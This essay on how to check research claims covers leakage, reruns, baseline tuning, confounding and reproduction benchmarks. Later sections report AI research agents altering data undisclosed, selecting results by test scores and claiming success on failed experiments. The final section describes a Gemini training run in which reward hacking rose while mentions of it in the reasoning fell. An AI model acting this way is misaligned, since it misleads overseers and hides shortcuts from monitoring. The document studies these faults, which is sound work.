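Data leakage, an overlap between the training and test data, is a fault in the design of an experiment. A program can find exact copies in minutes by comparing the files. If images have been cropped or resized, the program can only list similar pairs, and a person has to judge them. Even so, this check may take less time than rerunning the experiment. Reviewers miss such faults mostly because they don't think to look for them, and they are less likely to look when a rerun matches the reported numbers exactly.

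A rerun can also reproduce a reported number that didn't come from an experiment. A script that only prints "91.2%" would pass a careless rerun. Ma counts results that the stated procedure didn't produce as one of the new problems in AI-generated research. A reviewer can guard against this by deleting all saved outputs, disconnecting the machine from the internet, running everything from scratch and tracing the final number back to the raw predictions.

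### Writing the code again

Reimplementing a method takes much longer than rerunning it. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to write all the code for the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. It estimates that this work takes a human expert at least several days per paper.

Grading an attempt to reproduce a paper is a large job too. Each paper has a rubric, written with help from one of its original authors, that divides it into small pass-or-fail requirements. One might be that the program has trained a certain model with the stated settings, and another that removing a component lowers the score. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, an average of 416 per paper. Each rubric took an expert several full days to write, and grading one attempt by hand took tens of hours.

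An AI judge could grade an attempt for about $66. It agreed with human graders on roughly 83% of items, so it would disagree with them on about 70 items in an average rubric. Some of these disagreements cancel out in the total score, but the canceling doesn't help a person who wants to know whether one particular result was reproduced.

Eight people who held or were pursuing a PhD in machine learning tried to reproduce four of the papers. On three of them, the best of three attempts met 41.4% of the weighted requirements after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1 model. Both scores are low partly because papers omit so much. Starace and colleagues had to add clarifications from the original authors to every paper, and they note that the original authors' own code would often fall short of a perfect score.

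The AI scores are out of date. The survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) found no PaperBench results later than early 2025. Newer tests cover other fields. *PRBench* (March 2026) tested agents on reproducing the computations in 30 physics papers. The best overall score was 34%, and no agent reproduced a paper from start to finish.

The most recent evidence comes from UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026). Each of its 93 tasks concerns one claim from a paper in a field such as antenna design, chemistry or robotics, and agents have to use that field's specialist software. Experts spent about ten hours preparing and checking each task. The evaluators rerun every submission on a clean system without internet access and give credit only for evidence that this run produces. A matching number is not enough, because a simulation can give a plausible value while modelling the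 wrong physical system.

Ten agent setups, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, tried to reproduce the 93 claims, and the best fully reproduced 13. Seventy-one of the claims were not fully reproduced by any setup, although an expert had successfully run a reference version of all 93. Average scores for partial progress ranged from 27.5% to 59.1%, so the agents often did much of the work without completing it.

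This affects how much a reviewer can learn from an agent's failure. Suppose a result has a 50% chance of being reproducible, and the agent never reports a false success. If the agent reproduces 14% of reproducible results, its failure lowers the chance only to 46%, so for now a failed reimplementation is hardly evidence against the paper. If it reproduces 93%, as Claude Code did when rerunning existing code, its failure lowers the chance to about 7%, so a failed rerun by a good agent is a useful warning.

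A successful reimplementation is much stronger evidence than an exact rerun because it shows that the description was complete enough to follow and that the result holds under a different programmer's choices. Those choices can change the result even when everyone uses the same data. For each of 100 papers, SCORE asked at least five analysts to answer the original question in whatever way they thought best. The Center for Open Science reports that 74% of the analyses led to the original conclusion, but only 34% gave nearly the same effect size. An exact rerun would not have shown this variation, because it would have repeated the original analyst's choices.

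### Testing the claim on new data

New data can expose problems that the other two checks miss. For the invented paper, a team would collect new images, have people label them and see whether the advantage over the baseline remains. In the duplicates example, accuracy would probably fall towards 89.5%, but the team would have to check that the drop wasn't just because the new images were harder.

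SCORE also provides some of the best evidence on how often results pass this test. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The replications found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 claims, or 55.1%. The rate by paper was 49%. Other reasonable definitions of success gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, so a replication rate is incomplete without the definition used.

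The replications also needed many participants because small effects are harder to detect. The original studies reported correlations of about 0.25, while the new ones found about 0.10. A simple study needs about 160 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25, and about 1,050 to have the same chance with a correlation of 0.10. A team that plans a replication around the published effect may therefore recruit far too few people and get an inconclusive result.

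AI agents can help plan such a study and analyse its data. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) tests them on 39 social and behavioural claims without supplying the new data, as in a real replication. It grades 3,128 separate steps. But when the claim is about how people behave, someone still has to recruit participants and wait for their answers.

Replication takes so many resources that people need to choose which claims to replicate. SCORE tested whether forecasts could help them choose. Groups of people predicted the outcome correctly in 76% to 78% of cases, depending on the method, while none of three automated systems was consistently effective. The project began in 2019, so current systems may do better. Rerunning a paper's analysis is a poor substitute for these forecasts, because across SCORE a paper's result on one kind of check was only weakly related to its results on the others.

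## Fair baselines and sound experimental designs

The invented paper's fourth claim is that its rule beats the best existing method by 1.4 percentage points, and its fifth is that the experiments can show what the rule contributes. A reviewer could reproduce both methods' accuracies exactly and still not know whether either claim is true. The baseline might have scored higher if the authors had tuned it as carefully as their own method, and the rule might not have helped if it had been the only change.

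These checks take a lot of work because the decisive evidence is often missing from the paper. The authors may never have done the relevant runs, or may have discarded or not reported the results. Even basic facts about a comparison can be missing. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised and general-purpose AI models, relies most on twelve comparisons, and only four controlled or reported how much computing each side used.

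A mathematician can often fill a gap in a proof by thinking about it, but nobody can work out a baseline's score under different settings that way. The reviewer has to think of the missing comparison, and then somebody may have to run it.

### How 50 tries beat one

Suppose the new rule and the baseline are equally good, and the accuracy of each varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The authors run the baseline once, but they run the new rule 50 times, adjusting it as they go, and report its best score. A method's tuning budget is the number of trials used to choose its settings before its score is reported. Here it is 50 for the new rule and 1 for the baseline.

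If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 50 is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The new rule would then appear better by an average of about 1.1 points (2.25 × 0.5), even if the methods were equally good. The average lead would be 0.8 points with ten tries and 1.6 with a thousand. With 50 tries against one, a lead of at least 1.4 points, like the one in the invented paper, would appear about 30% of the time.

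This is usually called the winner's curse, and *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) studies it in comparisons between tuned AI systems and default ones. When the 50 tries differ only by luck, a reviewer can expose the problem by rerunning the winning version with new random seeds. Its average over five or ten more runs should fall to about the baseline's level.

Tuning usually also has a real effect, because some settings work better than others. The winning version then keeps its lead however often the reviewer reruns it. That lead may come from the tuning rather than the method, and the only way to find out is to tune the baseline too.

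### The cost of a fair comparison

If one training run takes 8 GPU-hours, giving the baseline the same 50 tries takes 400 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $800, and it takes nearly 17 days on one GPU or 8 hours on 50. A paper that compares its method with five baselines on three datasets would need 15 such searches, which would cost $12,000.

An expert also has to decide which settings to vary and over what range, and these choices can decide the outcome. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows this for optimizers, the rules that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best value for weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters from growing too large, was about 0.1 for the standard optimizer, AdamW, but about 0.6 for a similar one called Lion. Trying values from 0.05 to 0.2 for both would look fair but put Lion at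 a disadvantage.

Choosing the range might take a specialist half a day, and longer in an unfamiliar area. A smaller experiment doesn't reduce this time. If a model trains in one minute, the 50 runs take less than an hour, but somebody still has to know where to search.

Giving each method the same number of tuning trials isn't always fair. A method with seven settings needs more trials than one with two, and an established baseline may need only a single run if other people have spent years improving its default values. A reviewer therefore can't judge a comparison only by counting trials.

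### Audits that tuned the old methods

Researchers have repeatedly found that reported gains shrink when someone takes more care with the baseline. In an early example, *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997, with two newer designs on predicting the next word in a text, using perplexity as the score (lower is better).

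On a standard collection of news text, where lower scores are better, the best earlier LSTM in Melis and colleagues' comparison had scored 69.0, and the recurrent highway network, a newer design, had scored 65.4. After an automated search for good settings, the LSTM scored 58.3 and the newer network 62.2. The LSTM also scored better on a second dataset, and the two tied on a third. Tuning helped the newer network much less, probably because its inventors had already tuned it while developing it, which Melis and colleagues consider nearly unavoidable.

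The search took about 1,500 trials for one of the models, so luck could have played a large part. To check, the team retrained the winning models with new random seeds. The scores from the search were only about one standard deviation better than the average of the new runs. If all 1,500 trials had been equally good and differed only by luck, the expected gap would have been more than three standard deviations. Most of the gain from tuning was therefore real, and a reviewer could not have dismissed it by rerunning the winning model.

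*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined a field that trains networks to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search. Many papers in the field had reported improvements of more than 100% over the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. The team tuned each of 14 methods for 50 rounds on each of three datasets. Each round trained the network four times, for a total of about 8,400 training runs.

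The 2006 method then came first on photographs of birds, finding a matching image 68.1% of the time. On cars and on products for sale, it was 3 to 4 points behind the best method. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the 2006 method's low published scores to a 2016 paper that had made poor use of the training data. The same paper had set a key value for another classic method to 1, when the best value was around 0.1. Most later papers copied the low scores without running the old methods.

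The largest of these audits covers programs that use machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, found 76 articles claiming to beat a standard numerical method, and judged that 60 of them (79%) had used a weak baseline. They applied two rules:

1. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time.
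2. The standard method must be an efficient one for that problem.

The first rule matters because a standard solver can run many times faster when its answer can be less precise. If a study compares a rough answer from a neural network with a very precise one from the solver, some or all of the network's apparent speed advantage may come from the difference in precision.

McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and in seven the standard method did better. A claimed 24-fold speedup became a tenfold slowdown. In another article, a method reported as 1,000 times faster was only 7 times faster, which is still useful. The ten were mostly highly cited articles on simple problems, so the share may differ among the other 66.

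They also found evidence that authors leave out unfavourable comparisons. Of the 76 articles that claimed a gain, 61 mentioned speed or the amount of computation needed in the abstract. In a random sample of 60 articles about a method known to be slower than standard solvers, only 5 compared its efficiency in the abstract and 7 did so anywhere. A reviewer who reads only what authors chose to report would therefore get a far too favourable picture of the field.

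### Audits from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has the same problem. Several papers claimed that new optimizers train language models twice as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that the AdamW baseline often came from a widely copied training recipe with a poorly chosen learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. For a small model, changing only the learning rate could make AdamW almost twice as fast.

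They then tuned eleven optimizers, including AdamW, by changing one setting at a time and keeping each change that clearly helped. The best alternative was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with about 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The paper that introduced an optimizer called Soap was one of the few that had tuned its baseline separately, and the speedup it claimed, 1.4 times, was the most realistic.

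Careful audits can also produce conflicting results. Wen and colleagues found that Muon was one of the best optimizers in their tests, but two others beat it in a parallel study by Semenov and colleagues. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is that the other team's most heavily tuned experiments processed much less text in each training step. The learning rates also differed. Both teams had tuned extensively, and only a specialist would know to question the choices on which they differed.

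Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, separated the causes of one exaggerated speedup. Topology optimization works out where to put material in a structure, for example to make it as stiff as possible. They tested a neural network that generates such designs and corrected the comparison one step at a time:

| How the two methods were compared | Speedup of the neural network |
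|---|---|
| Running times published in the original article | 134× |
| Both released programs on the same workstation | 78.6× |
| An efficient version of the same classical algorithm | 18.6× |
| The efficient version, stopped once its design is equally stiff | 3.5× |

The last figure is the best case for the classical program, because Yang and Wang chose the stopping point after seeing the runs. They also tested seven other methods. When they required equal stiffness, one was slower than the classical program on all six two-dimensional problems. Of the other six methods, two kept their advantage, one had a smaller advantage, one became slower, and two could not be compared fairly. A large claimed speedup is a reason to check, but some of these claims hold up.

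AI agents that tune software make the same kind of comparison when they report speedups. *AutoTuneBench* (2026) describes an agent whose best version of a small GPU program ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive file it started from, but only 2.03 times as fast as the version the search actually improved on. In an earlier public case involving Sakana, a fairer comparison reduced the speedup of the same code from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

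*AutoTuneBench* also reports that one configuration cut running time by a factor of 1.17 on one machine and had almost no effect on another machine of the same model. A reviewer who reran it on the second machine might wrongly call the reported speedup exaggerated.

### Three ways a design can fail

The invented paper's fifth claim, that its design is sound, can fail even if the authors tuned every method fairly.

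Besides the duplicate images described earlier, data leakage can occur when researchers use test scores to make decisions, because information from the test data then reaches the model or the analysis too early. Musgrave and colleagues found that most papers on image similarity set aside no separate data for choosing settings. Many measured test accuracy at intervals during training and reported the highest value. This is another case of reporting the best of many tries, and it can inflate the score even when no test image is in the training data.

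Kapoor and Narayanan surveyed leakage in science that uses machine learning. According to McGreivy and Hakim's summary, the survey drew on 22 articles that had found problems in 294 papers across 17 fields. It includes only errors that people happened to look for and find, so it can't show what share of all papers has leakage.

A comparison is confounded when something other than the method under study differs between the runs and could explain the result. A widely cited 2017 paper claimed a large gain on an image similarity task, but it used a newer network than the methods it was compared with. Musgrave and colleagues tested both networks before any training on the task. On bird photographs, the newer network scored 48.7% and the older one 41.1%, so much of the gain probably came from the network.

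Some confounders appear only in the code. The program for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training, which the paper didn't mention. According to a comment in the code, freezing it improved the result on the bird photographs by 2 points.

Some unfair comparisons leave no trace in the code. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) examines comparisons between programs that choose and train models automatically within a time limit. After a change to one such program, its wins rose from 70 to 91 of 131 datasets, but the 21 extra wins came from a heavier load on the machine during the second round of tests. The load meant that two rival programs completed fewer trials before stopping at the time limit, while the changed program ran past the limit.

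In the invented paper, the confounder could be the slower training mentioned earlier, since giving images less weight makes each training step smaller. Somebody could test this by reducing the weights of randomly chosen images by the same total amount. Five such runs would take only 40 GPU-hours. Thinking of the comparison is harder, because a reviewer has no reason to look for an effect of slower training if the paper doesn't mention the possibility.

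A measurement fault occurs when a score doesn't measure what it is supposed to. One common score for image similarity compares the groups that a network forms with the true categories. Musgrave and colleagues found that an untrained network scored 81 out of 100 on a dataset of products with about 20,000 categories, but 24 on a dataset of birds with about 200. A paper reporting 85 on the products might therefore have shown very little, since that is only 4 points above the untrained network.

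*Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) examined AI systems that write software tests and revise them using feedback. It first judged the tests against a single reference program, and feedback appeared to improve the results by 10.6 points for one model and 13.4 for another. Both gains disappeared when it judged the same tests against a panel of accepted programs. Adding a second program to the check would have revealed most of the inflation.

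### Hidden faults in research by AI systems

AI systems can try many versions of an experiment quickly, which gives them more chances to select a lucky or misleading one. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out research and write the paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task about sequences of coloured shapes so that neither system could have seen it in training, and looked for four faults:

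| Fault | How they tested for it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | Offer 20 datasets of hidden difficulty, with a reference score for each | The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group, up from 18% without the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list. |
| Data leakage | Corrupt 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits an honest score to about 80% or 70% | Neither system used the test data in training. Some scores reached 100% because The AI Scientist v2 had replaced or cut down the data. |
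| Misusing measures | Offer two equally valid measures that give different scores | Neither system favoured the more flattering measure, but the order in which the task listed them affected the choice. |
| Selecting results afterwards | Take five candidate projects and reverse their test scores | The AI Scientist v2 chose the project with the worst training results 49% of the time, up from 0%. |

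The last fault is the most worrying because it builds the best-of-50 problem into the system. The component that selects which project to report has access to the test scores, which strongly affect its selection. Agent Laboratory had the same weakness to a lesser degree. The undisclosed changes to the data are nearly as bad, since the finished paper may describe an experiment on data that the system didn't use.

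Luo and colleagues then tested how well an AI model could detect these faults. Half of the projects it examined had the fault in question. When the model had only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, no better than chance. When it also had the code and the logs of what the system had done, it was right 74% of the time. The improvement was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

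The auditor caught 78% of the faults but also flagged 30% of the sound projects. If 20 of 100 projects had a particular fault, the auditor would flag about 16 of them and 24 of the other 80, so a person would have to examine 40 projects to find 16 faulty ones. The auditor was a small model from early 2025, and current models would probably do better with the same logs. A better model would help less when it had only the paper, because the paper leaves out some of the evidence. The researchers had to plant some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to notice than natural ones.

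Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe what such faults look like in practice. They used six AI agents and Claude Code to attempt four machine-learning projects with little human help. Three failed:

- **Coordinating with unfamiliar partners:** the system wrote simplified code in place of the proposed method, and kept returning to an outdated software library.
- **Planning under uncertainty:** the system dropped the planned search method when training proved too slow. It then tested the replacement on a game so easy that both it and the baseline avoided every disaster. It also used only one random seed.
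- **Learning from images:** the system rebuilt the baseline incorrectly and fed it rewards of zero, so part of it had nothing to learn from. The baseline performed 95% below its established level, and the system went on to test its hypothesis anyway.

The fourth project tested whether inconsistent answers from a chatbot reveal an attempt to get around its safety training. The method missed 85% to 98% of the attempts, and the system turned the project into a study of why it failed. A conference for AI-written research accepted the paper, one of 48 it took from 254 submissions. People still had to point out meaningless output that the system had not flagged.

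An AI agent that reviewed the experiments caught the worst problems in the second and third projects, including the easy game and the broken baseline. But the agents tended to announce success when an experiment had clearly failed. Trehan and Chopra trace this partly to agents judging results from summary reports, and recommend checking the raw output instead. They ran four projects once each, using models from 2025, so they can't say how common these faults are.

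Problems like the change of method in the second project have occurred elsewhere. In *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of such systems, Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) report code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm.

### What a checklist can cover

Some of these checks need only a careful reader with access to the code, while others depend on knowing the field:

| What to check | Questions for a checklist | Questions for a specialist |
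|---|---|---|
| Tuning | How many trials did each method get? Did the authors run the baseline or copy its score? | Did the search include settings that suit the baseline? |
| Choice of baseline | Does the abstract use the strongest baseline in the paper? | Does a stronger method exist that the paper leaves out? |
| Speed | Did both methods run on the same machine and reach the same quality? | Is the older program an efficient one? |
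| Data leakage | Do any test examples also appear in training? Did test scores guide any decision? | Are examples that look different really independent? |
| Confounding | What differs between the two sets of runs besides the method? | Which of those differences could explain the result? |
| Measurement | What does an untrained model score? | Does a higher score mean what the paper says it means? |

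One of McGreivy and Hakim's two rules is also easier to check than the other. A reader can usually see from the paper whether both methods reached the same accuracy. It is much harder to know whether the standard method was efficient, and they say that even people with years of experience can struggle to predict which solver will be fastest on a given problem.

Control runs can also become routine. *Phantom Gains* (2026) examines claims that a model has improved itself enough to solve competition problems it could not solve before. The researchers evaluated a model twice without training it in between. Seven problems that it had failed 128 times in the first round appeared newly solvable in the second, because the model answered each one correctly once in 128 attempts. After training with one method, eleven such problems had between 2 and 49 correct answers each. A reviewer can ask for a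 control like this without knowing anything about the training method.

Kapoor and colleagues have published a general 32-item checklist for science that uses machine learning. An audit by Yang and Wang, which cites the checklist, shows that even simple questions leave room for judgment. They used two language models to check 57 articles, 28 of which claimed a speedup. The models flagged 8 of those 28 for giving no evidence that the compared designs were equally good. When Yang and Wang reviewed the same articles themselves, they counted 11.

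A comparison can also satisfy a checklist and still mislead. The researchers who introduced the Sophia optimizer tuned the learning rate of their AdamW baseline. But their code didn't fully shuffle the training text, according to Wen and colleagues, and this made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. When Wen and colleagues tested Sophia with shuffled text, it gave no significant speedup on models below 0.5 billion parameters. A reviewer who only asked whether the baseline had been tuned would have missed the problem. To find it, they would have needed to know which learning rates normally suit AdamW, and then look in the code that loads the data for the reason this one was so low.

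## What a result means and whether an idea is worth pursuing

Interpreting a result means going from what was measured to a claim about why it happened or where else it will hold. The invented paper's sixth claim, that the rule works because it makes the classifier ignore mislabelled images, is an interpretation. A reviewer could confirm that the baseline was well tuned, that no test data leaked into training and that the 1.4-point gain is real, and still not know whether this explanation is right.

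To check an interpretation, someone has to think of other explanations for the same result, then find evidence that would differ depending on which explanation is true. The 1.4-point gain can't distinguish between the proposed explanations, because they all predict it.

### Rival explanations

The invented rule might help because it slows down training, the confounder described earlier. It might also help because it gives less weight to difficult images, whether or not their labels are wrong. Two experiments would separate these explanations from the authors' own:

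| Explanation | Use the rule on perfectly labelled data | Reduce the weight of random images instead |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier ignores mislabelled images | No gain | No gain |
| Training slows down | Gain | Gain |
| Difficult images count for less | Gain | No gain |

Suppose neither experiment shows a gain, as the authors' explanation predicts. A specialist might then point out that most of the wrong labels were on images labelled "dog". Giving those images less weight also reduces the influence of the whole dog category, which could explain why the rule helps. This fourth explanation also predicts no gain in either experiment, so the authors need a third experiment to distinguish it from theirs.

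Nobody can know when this list is complete. Philosophers of science call this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Suppose a reviewer initially gives the paper's explanation a 60% chance, the two rivals in the table 30% between them, and explanations nobody has thought of 10%. Suppose also that the two experiments' results had a 90% chance of occurring if the paper's explanation is right, 5% if either named rival is right, and 50% if something else is. The chances then become about 89%, 2.5% and 8%. The experiments nearly rule out the named rivals but hardly change the chance of an unnamed one, because nobody designed an experiment to test it. The reviewer also had to guess the initial 10%.

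Confidence in an explanation depends partly on how likely it is that everyone has missed something, and more hours of review don't reliably make that less likely. Even a specialist who has seen many similar explanations fail can only guess at this likelihood, though they can guess better than a newcomer.

Claims that a result will hold elsewhere are also open-ended. The wrong labels in the invented paper were probably created by changing some at random, so that it was known which ones were wrong. People who label images make different mistakes, such as calling a husky a wolf, and a rule that catches random errors may miss these. An experiment with human errors would show whether the rule catches them in that set of images. It would be weaker evidence about medical scans, where the labellers are doctors and the difficult cases may matter most.

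### When many teams analyse the same data

Experts can disagree even before they start to explain a result. In several large studies, many research teams worked separately on the same question with the same data.

| Study | Question | Teams | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) | Do football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? | 29 | 20 teams found a statistically significant effect and 9 did not |
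| Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020) | Do brain scans of people deciding whether to gamble support nine hypotheses? | 70 | For five of the hypotheses, between 21% and 37% of teams said yes |
| Breznau and colleagues (2022) | Does immigration reduce public support for social policies? | 73 | Estimates pointed in both directions |

The red-card study, *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, measured the effect of skin tone as an odds ratio, which is 1 if skin tone makes no difference. The teams' estimates ranged from 0.89, a slight effect in the opposite direction, to 2.93, nearly three times the odds of a red card. The median was 1.31. The 29 teams had to decide which other facts about a player to account for, such as position or league, and they used 21 different combinations.

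A reviewer couldn't have found the right answer by picking the best analysts. The teams' expertise, their earlier beliefs and the analysts' ratings of each other's work all explained little of the spread. In the immigration study, the organisers recorded each team's decisions, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained.

Counting yes and no answers probably exaggerates the disagreement in these studies. Two teams with almost the same estimate can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for statistical significance. In the brain-scan study, teams that reached different conclusions often had very similar maps of brain activity at an earlier stage, and pooling the maps gave a clear consensus about which regions were active. The teams also mostly agreed on the other four hypotheses. About 84% accepted one, and about 94% rejected each of the other three.

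Even so, a second analysis takes about as long as the first and may not settle much. The second team can't just read the first team's report, because the report shows only that one set of choices was defensible. If an editor had picked two of the 29 red-card teams at random, there would have been a 44% chance that one found a significant effect and the other didn't. A third team would break the tie, but its result would show only which choices are more common among analysts.

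Even if all 29 teams had agreed on an odds ratio of 1.31, they might not have known the reason for it. Referees might be biased, or players with darker skin might more often play in positions that involve hard tackles. Some teams adjusted for position, but none could adjust for things the data didn't record, such as how rough each tackle was.

### Accuracy by kind of statement

An evaluation of the AI system Kosmos allows a direct comparison between interpretations and other statements. Given a dataset and a research goal, Kosmos spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and proposing hypotheses, then writes reports. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked expert scientists to mark each as supported or refuted. The experts couldn't see the code or papers Kosmos cited, so they had to do their own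 analysis or literature search.

| Kind of statement | Accurate | Number of statements implied by the percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation combining the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

The evaluation covered only 19 interpretive statements, so the true accuracy of such statements could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The gap between interpretation and data analysis is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The statements came from just three reports, and Kosmos's developers ran the evaluation. Newer systems may do better.

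The verdicts on interpretations are also less reliable. An expert can repeat an analysis to see whether they get the same number, or look up what a published paper found. The same work can make an interpretation more plausible, but it can't rule out every other explanation. Some of the 11 could still be wrong for reasons nobody has thought of, and some of the other 8 could be right.

The overall figure of 79.4% doesn't show this difference, and the interpretation is usually what a reader wants most. If a conclusion depends on one statement of each kind, and errors occur independently, the chance that all three are accurate is 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or about 41%.

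Kosmos attaches a source to every statement, either a published paper or a notebook containing the code it ran. This makes the first two kinds faster to check, because the reader knows where to look. The sources help less with interpretations. A notebook can show that two quantities rose together, but checking whether an interpretation is the best explanation of everything else in the report takes more than any single notebook or paper.

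### The same numbers and an open question

One of Kosmos's analyses shows how much these checks can differ. Kamal and colleagues had studied a group of neurons that control body temperature in mice. Activating them cools the animal and seems to protect its brain from injury, which could be due to the cooling or to something else the neurons do. To find out which, the researchers activated the neurons in two groups of mice, letting one group cool and keeping the other warm. Only the cooled mice had smaller brain injuries than untreated mice, so the protection depends on cooling. Separating the two explanations required an extra group of animals that someone had to think of in advance.

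Kosmos had to work out from measurements of chemicals in the mice's brains which changes might explain the protection. Its estimates for the 15 most affected chemicals matched the original analysis almost perfectly (R² = 0.998). It also reached the same interpretation, that the cooled brain saves energy by recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA.

Kosmos then went further than the human researchers and tried to rule out a rival explanation, that the brain was making these molecules from scratch. It looked for a correlation between the finished molecules and the raw materials for making new ones, found no strong relationship, and concluded that recycling was more likely. But Mitchener and colleagues point out that the data can't settle this, because they only show how much of each chemical was present at one moment. Telling the two processes apart requires measuring how fast each one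 runs.

A reviewer who reran Kosmos's code would have reproduced the missing correlation exactly. To notice the problem, the reviewer would have needed to know what this kind of measurement can't show, and fixing it would take new experiments on mice. The agreement between Kosmos and the original researchers adds little evidence, because both relied on the same snapshot. The researchers were also more careful, writing only that recycling "could support" the brain's energy supply.

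### Testing an idea by carrying it out

People also have to judge research ideas, and AI systems can produce thousands of them. A proposal takes minutes to read but contains no results, so the reader has to guess whether the idea would work.

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si et al., 2025) measured how well such guesses hold up. In earlier work, experts had rated AI ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, without knowing which were which. The new study randomly assigned each of 43 expert researchers an idea written by an AI system or a human expert. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's origin.

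*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average ratings, on a ten-point scale, changed between the proposal and the finished project:

| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on effectiveness, 6.00 to 4.83. That lead disappeared after people tried them, when the AI ideas scored 4.13 and the human ideas 4.78. The later difference wasn't statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that human ideas are better.

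The study also ruled out the possibility that the researchers had made the AI ideas worse by changing them along the way. Part of the drop occurs because reviewers of a finished project can see the results, instead of speculating about whether a proposal will work, and expect more rigorous experiments. But this applies to both AI and human ideas, and the human ideas dropped much less.

The way the AI system chose its ideas may explain some of the difference. It generated 4,000 candidates on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament where an AI judge compared them in pairs. The winners were the ideas that looked best on paper, so the winner's curse could apply here too. Human researchers also choose their best ideas, but from far fewer candidates, and they may have a better sense of what goes wrong in practice. The AI ideas date from 2024, and newer models may be better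 at predicting such problems.

At 100 hours each, testing the 43 ideas took more than 4,300 hours, or over two years of full-time work for one person. When testing takes that long, even a weak filter is valuable. Suppose one idea in ten is good. Testing 100 ideas takes 10,000 hours and finds 10 good ones, or 1,000 hours for each. Suppose instead that an expert first spends half an hour on each proposal and keeps 80% of the good ideas and 40% of the bad ones. That leaves 44 ideas, 8 of them good. Reviewing all the proposals and testing those 44 takes 4,450 hours, or about 556 for each good idea, although the filter discards two good ideas. If the ideas come from a system that has learned to impress the expert, the filter keeps a larger share of the bad ones and saves less time.

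AI agents can now carry out many ideas, which greatly reduces the time people spend on them. Kong and colleagues cite a system that produces a complete research paper for about $15. But the result still needs the checks described in the earlier sections, and a failure is especially hard to interpret because the idea may have been bad or the agent may have carried it out badly, as when a system in Trehan and Chopra's experiments fed its baseline rewards of zero. Si and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how an idea will turn out, and using the results of finished experiments to improve the next round of ideas. Both would first need a large number of ideas that people or agents had carried out properly.

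### Fewer mentions of shortcuts

Research on AI safety depends heavily on interpretation, because developers want to know why a model behaves well and whether it will continue to. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by exploiting a fault in the test.

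During training, terms related to shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning. From this figure alone, a reader can't tell whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts or just writing about them less.

People can tell these apart by looking at the solutions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reporting that signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, while the share of shortcuts that the reasoning never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46, and the number mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. The 61% drop in related terms was therefore misleading about how often the model took shortcuts, and it probably also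 exaggerated how many the model had stopped mentioning.

The drop could have had another cause, since models might write less about shortcuts as training goes on. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in the similar run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop. The comparison doesn't show how the same penalty would affect a much larger model.

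### Better behaviour with two explanations

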